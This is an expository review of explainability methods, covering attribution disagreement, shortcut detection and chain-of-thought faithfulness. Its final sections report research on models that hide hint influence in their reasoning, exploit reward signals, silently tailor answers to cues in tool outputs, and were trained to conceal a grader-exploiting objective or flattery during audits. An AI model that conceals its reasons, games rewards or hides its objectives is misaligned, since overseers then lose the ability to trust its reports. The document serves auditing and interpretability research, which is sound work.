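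Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that gradients and SHAP compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to match, and they don't for the payment above. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and approximate their results well enough before treating a difference as a real conflict. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to features that interact or are correlated, and looks for groups of cases where the methods agree.

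Agreement between explanation methods is only modest reassurance, however. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that methods can agree and all be wrong. The same problem arises when one model checks another and both make the same errors. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more. That may reduce confusion, but agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations are right when a developer has trained for it.

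Explanations can also differ because the models differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same prediction for the same case, across 20 data sets. In 76.8% of comparisons, at least one of the three most important features was different. On census data, a person's sex could be among the top three for one model but not for the other. A fairness auditor would raise a concern about only one of the two models, and both explanations could be faithful.

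When features are correlated, a ranking of their importance can change from one training run to the next. Suppose a data set records each payment in both euros and dollars. One training run might produce a model that relies mainly on euros, and another a model that relies mainly on dollars. A ranking that puts the same currency first both times is wrong about one of the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across runs, and order every pair of such features. An analyst can avoid the conflict by ranking the two features as tied.

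### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution does not in general mean that raising the feature would raise the output, nor does a zero attribution mean that the feature has no effect. Users often draw these conclusions. For example, researchers studying clinical trials concluded from near-zero SHAP values that some eligibility criteria did not affect the trials' survival results.

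The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

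With one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, so that the attribution must equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0:

| Model | Attribution | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 4x − 3x² | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| x(1 − x) | 0 | 0 | −0.11 |

The models x and 4x − 3x² have the same attribution, but raising x above 1 increases the output of the first and decreases the output of the second. The model x(1 − x) has an attribution of zero, although its output changes with x. Each attribution correctly describes the change in output from x = 0 to x = 1, but that change does not determine what happens just above 1. The gradients at x = 1 are 1, −2 and −1 respectively, so they would correctly show whether each output rises or falls there.

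By the general theorem, any behaviour near the input is compatible with any attribution. We can show this by choosing any behaviour and any number, then building a model that depends on one feature alone and behaves as chosen near the input. Linearity lets us treat that feature separately, and completeness makes its attribution equal to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baseline. At least part of the baseline lies outside the region near the input, so we can adjust the model on that part until the attribution equals the chosen number.

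The model has to be flexible enough for this adjustment, as ordinary neural networks are. Suppose a user applies a rule to the attribution to decide whether raising the feature would raise the output. If the rule is right at least 90% of the time for every model whose output rises, there are models whose output falls for which it is right at most 10% of the time, which is the same trade-off as guessing "rises" at random 90% of the time.

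### What an explanation rules out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what a person can learn about a model's outputs on other cases from an explanation of one output. The person starts with a class of models that might contain the actual model, such as all decision trees. Seeing one output rules out the models that would have given a different one. An explanation is informative if it then narrows the possible outputs on other cases. More exactly, there must be some chance that, on a random sample of cases, the remaining models can no longer produce every combination of outputs that was possible before the explanation.

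For example, suppose a model gives an output of 1 for an input of 1, and its gradient there is 2. If the model is a straight line, its output at 3 must be 5. But now consider

f(x) = x + 0.001 sin(3000x).

A model's output can always be within 0.001 of its input x while its gradient swings between −2 and 4. A user who cannot rule out such wiggles in the output learns nothing from the gradient about outputs at other points, even though the gradient is exact.

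Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods. Some of these results concern decision trees, which classify a case through a series of yes/no questions. A tree's depth is the largest number of questions it can use for one case.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Becomes informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable models | The gradient has a known limit on its size and on how fast it changes |
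| SHAP | Trees of unlimited depth | The depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of unlimited depth | The depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of unlimited depth and all differentiable models | The depth has a known limit |

SHAP fails on deep trees because a payment's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with that payment. A deep tree can isolate any finite number of cases that share none in tiny regions and give them any outputs without changing the SHAP values. Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them.

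An anchor with 100% precision is informative even for deep trees, because it guarantees the output across a region. A counterfactual known to be the closest is also informative, because every nearer case must get the original output. If the software finds a nearby counterfactual that may not be the closest, a customer who learns that a €1,300 payment would pass cannot conclude that a €1,200 payment would pass too.

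*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes software that tries to prove which features can vary within a set range without changing a network's output. In one example, a small network classified a breast tumour from nine measurements. The software proved that six of them could all vary by up to 0.6 without changing the classification, as long as the other three stayed fixed. It found that varying a seventh as well could change the output, and it ran out of time on the remaining two. Such proofs can take exponentially long in the worst case, though the new method gives useful results on networks with hundreds of thousands of activations. Even a complete proof would show only that the classification was stable, not that it was correct.

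"Informative" is a low standard, since an explanation can meet it by ruling out very little. But the test behind the negative results is also demanding, because it counts only what a user can exclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave to future work the question of what explanations make more or less probable. Their results cover tabular data, not text, and they accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For high-stakes uses, they suggest giving people information about the model's complexity or stability along with the explanation.

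### The case for using explanations anyway

A theorem about every possible model may not describe the models people actually train, which is a good reason not to treat all explanations as worthless. Training may favour fairly smooth models, and a bank's detector is unlikely to contain wiggles designed to make gradients misleading. For a linear model, SHAP and integrated gradients also correctly show which way each feature pushes the output, once the user allows for the feature's distance from the baseline.

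Bilodeau and colleagues anticipated it in two ways. They proved that, for simple models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn at random from a bell curve, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time for a range of baselines. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image, and used attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

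SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because the models there were simpler, but no method did well on images. These results show that the theorem's problem can occur in models that nobody designed to cause it, though the tests covered only two questions and fairly small networks, so attributions may not fail at everything.

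Another defence is that people expect too much of explanations. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare them to statistics that summarise a complicated function. A country's average income can be accurate without showing how many people are poor. Similarly, a SHAP value can be correct and useful, provided the user has a question that it answers.

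*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can also contribute to scientific knowledge. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that an approximation gives no direct access to how the model works. Oh replies that scientists are often more interested in understanding the world than the model, and that science has long relied on simplifications. If an explanation suggests that a protein affects a disease, researchers can test the protein in new experiments. The explanation is then useful as a source of hypotheses, while the evidence comes from the experiments. This defence is persuasive for research, but it offers less to a customer whose payment the bank has blocked.

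When the question is about the model itself, it is often possible to ask the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues obtained the right answers for their own tests by changing one feature slightly, running the network on 20 altered copies of the case, and looking at the outputs. They also proved that repeated queries can reliably detect whether a model responds to a feature, if there is a known limit on how fast its output can change. When n queries vary one feature at random, the chance of detecting a response is at least

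1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is how far the feature can move, and L is the limit on the rate of change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a chance of about 92%. Detecting a response to ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, takes roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

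Many practical questions involve only one or two features. A bank that wants to know whether the time of day affected its decision to block a payment can rerun the payment through the detector with each of the 24 hours and see which versions it flags. This requires no explanation method, and the answer is exact for that payment.

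## Using explanations to find models that are right for the wrong reasons

Rerunning a blocked payment through the model with each hour of the day helps only if somebody already suspects that the hour matters. The strongest argument for explanations is that they can point to an input nobody had suspected. This is most valuable when the model's outputs are correct, because the user then has no mistakes to investigate.

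Researchers call this problem the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* describes how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was responding to unintended changes in his handler's expression and posture. The equivalent in machine learning is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the available data but is not a valid basis for it. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier that told horses from cars. The explanations highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common on the horse pictures.

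Ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, the watermark predicts the answer in both, and the classifier scores well. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, note that performance can then drop sharply on data without the shortcut. An explanation might reveal the problem earlier, and producing one requires no labels.

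### Explaining an output that has no name

Most explanation methods start from an output with a known meaning, such as the probability of fraud. A representation is a list of numbers with no such meanings, so it is unclear which number to explain. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, explain them all at once by weighting each number by its own value. If a payment's representation is (3, 1), they apply a method such as SHAP to

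3 × (first number) + 1 × (second number).

For the payment itself, this equals 3² + 1² = 10, and the attributions add up to 10 minus a baseline. A feature gets a large attribution if it contributed to the numbers that are large for this payment.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes how to rewrite k-means clustering as a neural network, without retraining, so that explanation methods designed for networks also work on it. Suppose k-means has sorted payments into two groups whose centres, in suitable units of amount and distance from home, are at (1, 1) and (5, 3). A payment at (4, 1) has a squared distance of 9 + 0 = 9 from the first centre and 1 + 4 = 5 from the second, so it joins the second group by a margin of 4. The amount contributes 9 − 1 = 8 to that margin and the distance from home contributes 0 − 4 = −4, so the payment is in the second group because of its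 amount, despite being close to home.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models* (Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a change that would have moved the point to another cluster. All these methods explain why the algorithm grouped the data as it did, but they don't show whether the groups are real.

### Text printed on chest X-rays

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) carried out the most thorough search for shortcuts using such methods, described in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a preprint of a study later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They asked why a representation model treats two images as similar. They measured similarity by multiplying the model's lists of numbers for the two images, position by position, and adding the results.

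Their method, BiLRP, divides this total among pairs of features, one from each image. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from one output of a network and works backwards. At each layer, LRP divides a neuron's share among the neurons that fed it, until every pixel has a share. BiLRP does this for every number in both lists and combines the results:

BiLRP = Σ LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′)),

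where Φ_k(x) is the kth number for image x, the sum runs over k, and ⊗ means multiplying every share in one image by every share in the other.

Suppose two X-rays, A and B, both have the representation (1, 3). LRP traces the first number entirely to the lungs in both scans. It traces the second number entirely to printed text in scan A, but in scan B it assigns 2 to text and 1 to the lungs. The similarity is 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, which BiLRP divides as follows:

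| | Lungs in B | Text in B |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs in A | 1 | 0 |
| Text in A | 3 | 6 |

Most of the similarity comes from text in both scans, and only a tenth comes from the lungs in both. For real images, Kauffmann and colleagues add up the pixels' contributions in each patch and draw lines between the pairs of patches that contribute most.

Researchers applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of the image model CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions. When the model rated two scans from COVID-19 patients as similar, it did so mainly because of annotations printed on both scans. The match was correct, since both patients had the disease, but the model made it for the wrong reason.

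To see the consequences, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a simple COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations. They combined 2,597 older scans from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all without COVID-19, with 535 scans from a mixed collection on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. Since every positive scan came from GitHub, any feature that identified a scan as coming from the NIH also predicted that it was negative.

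The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative scans, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test scan correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub scans was only 75.2%. It misclassified 10 of the 25 COVID-negative GitHub scans (40%) as positive, compared with 14% of negative scans across both sources. With so few scans, the 95% interval for the 40% figure runs from about 21% to 61%, but even a 21% false positive rate would be a serious fault in a diagnostic tool.

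Kauffmann and colleagues present this gap before the BiLRP result. A hospital that tracked the sources of its scans could have found the gap without using explanations. But BiLRP required neither the source of each scan nor a diagnosis, and it suggested a cause. The annotations on GitHub's COVID-negative scans differed from those on the NIH scans, which would explain why the classifier mistook so many of the negative GitHub scans for positives. The gap alone does not prove this, because scans from many hospitals also differ in other ways.

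### Logos, people holding fish, and image noise

The test of cause and effect was more direct for ordinary photographs. BiLRP showed that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the lower left corner. Two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, matched the same pictures by the trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues then built a classifier of eight kinds of truck on each model and added a similar logo to every test image:

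| Model | Original accuracy | With logo added |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

Only the CLIP classifier got much worse, and 55% of its errors on the altered images came from mistaking other trucks for garbage trucks. When the researchers removed the few internal features that responded most to text, its accuracy with the logo rose back to 85.0%. They had used the explanation to identify a possible cause, confirmed it with a labeled test, and fixed the problem by removing those features.

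The evidence from pictures of fish is weaker. BiLRP found that all three models relied on the people holding the fish. On pictures with people, reweighted by kind of fish so that a person's presence was less of a clue, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for BarlowTwins and from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR. But SimCLR also scored only 78.4% on pictures without people, so its drop could have another cause. The errors are more persuasive evidence. For both models, over 70% of the errors on pictures with people were guesses of one of the six kinds of fish that people most often hold in the data, compared with 55% for the model trained with labels.

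Kauffmann and colleagues trace these shortcuts more to the training method than to the data. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text in an image often helps with that. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and detecting a person in the middle is often enough to do so. Such a flaw can pass to every system that developers build on the model, which is why BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* calls such models "a single point of failure".

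The last case was an anomaly detector that scores each image of a factory product by its distance from the nearest images of good products. It did well on five products, including bottles and pills, with an average F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught, and its maximum is 1.

A heat map of the pixels showed that the detector relied mostly on the real defects, but partly on the background. To find out what in the background mattered, Kauffmann and colleagues also broke each image into wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine grain. Converting an image into waves and back doesn't change the detector's output, but it lets LRP attribute that output to the waves as well as the pixels. Much of the background's contribution came from the finest patterns, such as wood grain and specks on pills.

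This suggested that the detector would be vulnerable to a change in image noise, even a reduction. Suppose noise adds 5 to every product's score, a defect adds another 4, and the alarm goes off at 7. Good products score 5 and defective ones 9. If cleaner images reduce the noise to 1, defective products score 5 and pass.

Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by shrinking the images with a better method, which smoothed away fine noise. The share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, and its F1 score fell to 0.80. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Adding a blur to the input before training brought the two detectors' scores on the smoother images to 0.93 and 0.96. An engineer who relied on the original test would have had no reason to expect the rise in missed defects.

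### Shortcuts planted on purpose

These successes do not show how often explanations fail to reveal a shortcut, because nobody knows how many other shortcuts the models had. Researchers measure this by planting a shortcut themselves. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

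They then checked whether each model relied on the shortcut by adding it to images that the model had put in other classes and measuring how often the model's answer switched to the class with the shortcut. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

Heat maps from models that relied on the tag usually highlighted it when it was in the picture. On hand X-rays, these maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0. No method reliably revealed the blur.

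The maps also gave false alarms, tending to highlight the tag even when a normal model ignored it. On dog photographs, plain gradients resembled the ideal map slightly more for the normal model (0.76) than for the one that relied on the tag (0.71). Someone looking at such a map could not tell which model had produced it.

A user who doesn't know about the tag may inspect only pictures without it. Maps from the two kinds of model were often quite different on these pictures, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. That seems right for a user with only one model, who can't compare its maps with a normal model's and couldn't infer from a changed map of a dog that the model relies on a tag missing from the picture.

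They also tried TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only if the user thought to test for them, and it struggled with the blur. In a study with 200 people, those who did not know about possible shortcuts did not reject the faulty models, whichever method they used. Among those who did know, only TCAV users rejected them.

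Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people can see in them. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 140 of these models to identify which kind of model an explanation came from, and tested it on the other 60, where guessing would score 50%. With heat maps of simple three-dimensional shapes, the classifier scored between 99% and 100%, even though the maps often contained nothing a person would notice. With flat shapes, it scored 72% to 83%.

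This is good evidence that a shortcut leaves traces throughout a model's explanations, but weaker evidence that anyone can use those traces to find an unknown shortcut. The classifier had learned from 140 models whose status was known, all built around the same shortcut it later had to detect, whereas a bank usually has one fraud detector and no such collection of models to learn from.

### Whether a highlighted watermark means anything

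Researchers still disagree about how well explanations detect shortcuts. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) calls detection by attribution "well established" and treats correcting the model as the remaining problem. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue that even the famous watermark result may have been partly luck.

Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about which animal was shown. The third had no watermarks. The researchers then compared five attribution methods on test pictures with and without the watermark.

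All five methods gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, regardless of which pictures the network was trained on. Whether the test picture had a watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, compared with only 2% to 3% for whether the watermark had been a shortcut or irrelevant during training. The area's importance was even higher for networks trained without watermarks. The methods seemed to respond mainly to bright, sharp-edged shapes, as an edge detector would.

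Clark and colleagues used one type of network and the methods' default settings, and they did not control how much importance the animals received. But two of the five methods were versions of LRP, with the same settings used when LRP highlighted the watermark in the horse pictures. The result therefore gives serious reason to doubt that a highlighted watermark proves a model is using a shortcut. The same doubt applies to text on an X-ray, which is just as conspicuous.

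It weakens the garbage truck result less. CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins processed the same photographs with the same type of network, and the method highlighted the logo only for CLIP. If the maps had depended only on how conspicuous the logo was, they should have highlighted it for all three. Adding the logo then hurt only CLIP's performance.

*Hide and Seek* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for explanations that use concepts instead of pixels. It varied how often a planted shortcut appeared, from 0% to 100% in 11 steps. As the models came to rely on the shortcut, the importance of the real concepts fell, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two data sets. The measure therefore reflects what a model has learned, at least across a series of models. A user with a single model would have only one value and would need something to compare it with.

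### What makes a shortcut findable

The tag was easier to find than the blur because a heat map can show only where something is. It cannot pinpoint a shortcut that covers the whole image or is missing from it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that had learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted in the training pictures, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A standard heat map of such a mistake could not show the missing patch, but tracing the output back to pixels in the training pictures revealed it.

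Sometimes a different kind of description makes a shortcut visible, as the wave patterns did for the factory detector. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extracted the parts of recordings that explained a classifier's outputs, had audio models describe them in words, and had a language model list the recurring concepts. In controlled tests, a person could tell from the list that a classifier was using laughter to detect applause.

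Such a list also helps users who do not know what to suspect, since it replaces hundreds of explanations with a few candidates. An older tool, SpRAy, clusters heat maps so that a person can look at a few typical ones. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly when the features are complex or when very few images lack the shortcut. The second condition is common where shortcuts do the most harm, because training puts little pressure on a model to learn anything else if the shortcut nearly always works.

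A suspected pattern still needs to be tested. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose suspicious patterns in a set of sentence pairs labelled as implication, contradiction or neither. They kept ten that were statistically linked to a label. For instance, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high when "never" appeared. They then edited the sentences to remove each pattern without changing the correct label, and checked whether the classifier's output changed.

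One language model, BERT, relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same sentence pairs, relied on six. On a different task, judging whether reviews were positive, the test found no shortcut in use, and correcting for the suspected patterns did not help. Checking only the data for patterns would have produced false alarms in both cases.

The same kind of test can distinguish the networks that Clark and colleagues' heat maps could not. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, the scores of networks that had learned the watermark as a shortcut fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. Networks for which the watermark had always been irrelevant stayed at 0.89. When such a test is available, a false alarm wastes only the time needed to run it. A missed shortcut is worse, because nobody has a reason to run the test if the heat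 map looks sensible.

Such tests do not always need labels, as the earlier check with euros and cents showed, but a bank needs labels to count the frauds its detector misses because of a shortcut.

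## Language models' stated reasons and internal workings as evidence of reliability

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can mention any cause in plain words, including one that nobody suspected and no heat map could show. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought treated it as a way to make models interpretable. Among medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

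But a model can write a sensible argument for an answer it reached in some other way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to avoid this problem by studying the network's internal computation instead of the text it produces.

### Hints planted in the question

Nobody can list all the real causes of a model's answer, so researchers plant one. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B. Then they ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C." If the model switches to C, they assume the hint caused the change and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. If the model switches to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint on 21 of those, its faithfulness rate is 21/30, or 70%.

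Young (2026) writes in *Lie to Me* that Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They used cues such as an expert's supposed opinion, or worked examples in which the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their reasoning.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

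Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. A Claude model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference.

A second method of judging gave 82.6% overall. It first searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and referred only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The two methods disagreed most about the professor:

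| Hint | Acknowledged, Claude judge | Acknowledged, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The word search accepted any mention of the professor, while the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. A model can mention the opinion, appear to work out the answer independently, and still agree with the professor because of the hint.

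The wording of the hints can also affect the score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. The test can also attribute a change to a hint that did not cause it, because a model that answers B on some runs and C on others may switch by chance. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, and a rate of 70% does not mean that a user can trust 70% of the model's reasoning.

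Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning traces and none of its final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Cues that arrive during a task

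A language model working as an agent gets much of its information from documents and software tools, not from the user's question. For example, an assistant advising a user on a county vote about resettling refugees might read emails that reveal her politics, then tailor its advice to her views without mentioning this in its reasoning.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 models on such cases. They put the same cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue either summarized the user's preference or was raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. For answers that matched the preference, they counted how often the model's reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer.

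All 15 models stated this decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between the user's message and the tool result ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Gema and colleagues also calculated how often a model followed the preference silently:

silent following = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those that state the decision).

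If half of all answers match the preference and the model states the decision in its reasoning for 60% of those, it follows the preference without saying so in 20% of cases. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably eliminate the difference between the two locations in how often this happened.

These figures probably include some coincidences. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model took no firm position when the cue was absent, but each preference had just two sides, so an answer could match the user's side for reasons other than the cue. In those cases, the model had not tailored its answer, so there was no tailoring to disclose. Even so, a model whose reasoning mentions hints in a user's question may mention cues in the documents it reads much less often.

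Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on ordinary benchmark questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

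### Reasoning that leaves things out

An explanation can leave something out and still be accurate in what it does say. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) argues that the hint test confuses incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning. A network's computation is spread over a huge number of internal values, so any short written account must leave most of it out. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

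*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad that helps a model remember intermediate steps and plan. A model that needs to write down the steps of a long calculation will probably leave a useful record of them. But a professor's opinion can influence its answer without any written reasoning, so the hint test may concentrate on the influences that written reasoning is least likely to record.

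A language model's reasoning is worth reading, particularly on hard problems with many steps. But if a bank uses a model to review loan applications, reasoning that never mentions an applicant's nationality is weak evidence that nationality did not affect the decision. Changing the nationality and running the application again would provide much stronger evidence.

### From an internal pattern to a tested explanation

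Researchers who study a network's internals usually start by searching its activations for features, which are patterns that seem to represent something, such as rhyme or the Russian language. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carry out some step, such as choosing a rhyme. Both are hypotheses at first. To test one, researchers change the relevant activations while keeping the input the same, and check whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

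*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for generating hypotheses about what a language model's activations mean. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so it doesn't need labels for what the activations mean.

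They applied the tool to Claude Opus 4.6 as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model usually ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and calculated

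change = activation from edited text − activation from original text.

They then scaled this change and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but it is still good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme. A heat map of the prompt could not have shown this, because the planned word was not in the prompt.

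The intervention does not show that every detail of a description is true. Given a text about a historical dynasty, for example, the tool might name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more reliable.

The tool also helped the researchers trace a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian to prompts written in English. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

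### Auditing a model with a planted objective

Researchers can test an audit by planting an objective in a model and checking whether the audit finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from its grading system by exploiting the system's flaws, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

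This was a success for auditing, but only partly for looking inside the model. Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds text by meaning, was a good alternative to internal tools for searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have since had automated auditors investigate the same model using their description tool. These auditors found the root cause more often than auditors without the tool, and could do so without seeing the training data.

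Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or secretly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. An automated auditor questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right. This is a generous criterion, because a real auditor would still have to work out which guess was right.

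The auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used another language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that looked inside the model raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models easiest to audit, but made the auditor slightly worse on models with stronger training against confession.

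One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. In one version of the model, conversation alone revealed it in 1 of 16 audits. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features, raised this to 8. However, two tools that used only the model's outputs each revealed it in 15.

### A practical test of sparse autoencoders

Researchers in the field had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders, partly because they hoped these would reveal the concepts a model actually uses. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. If the autoencoders' features matched real concepts, a detector built from a few of them should keep working on new kinds of request.

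The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 labelled examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. Some harmful requests included text designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards, and some harmless ones looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful instruction in capital letters without following it.

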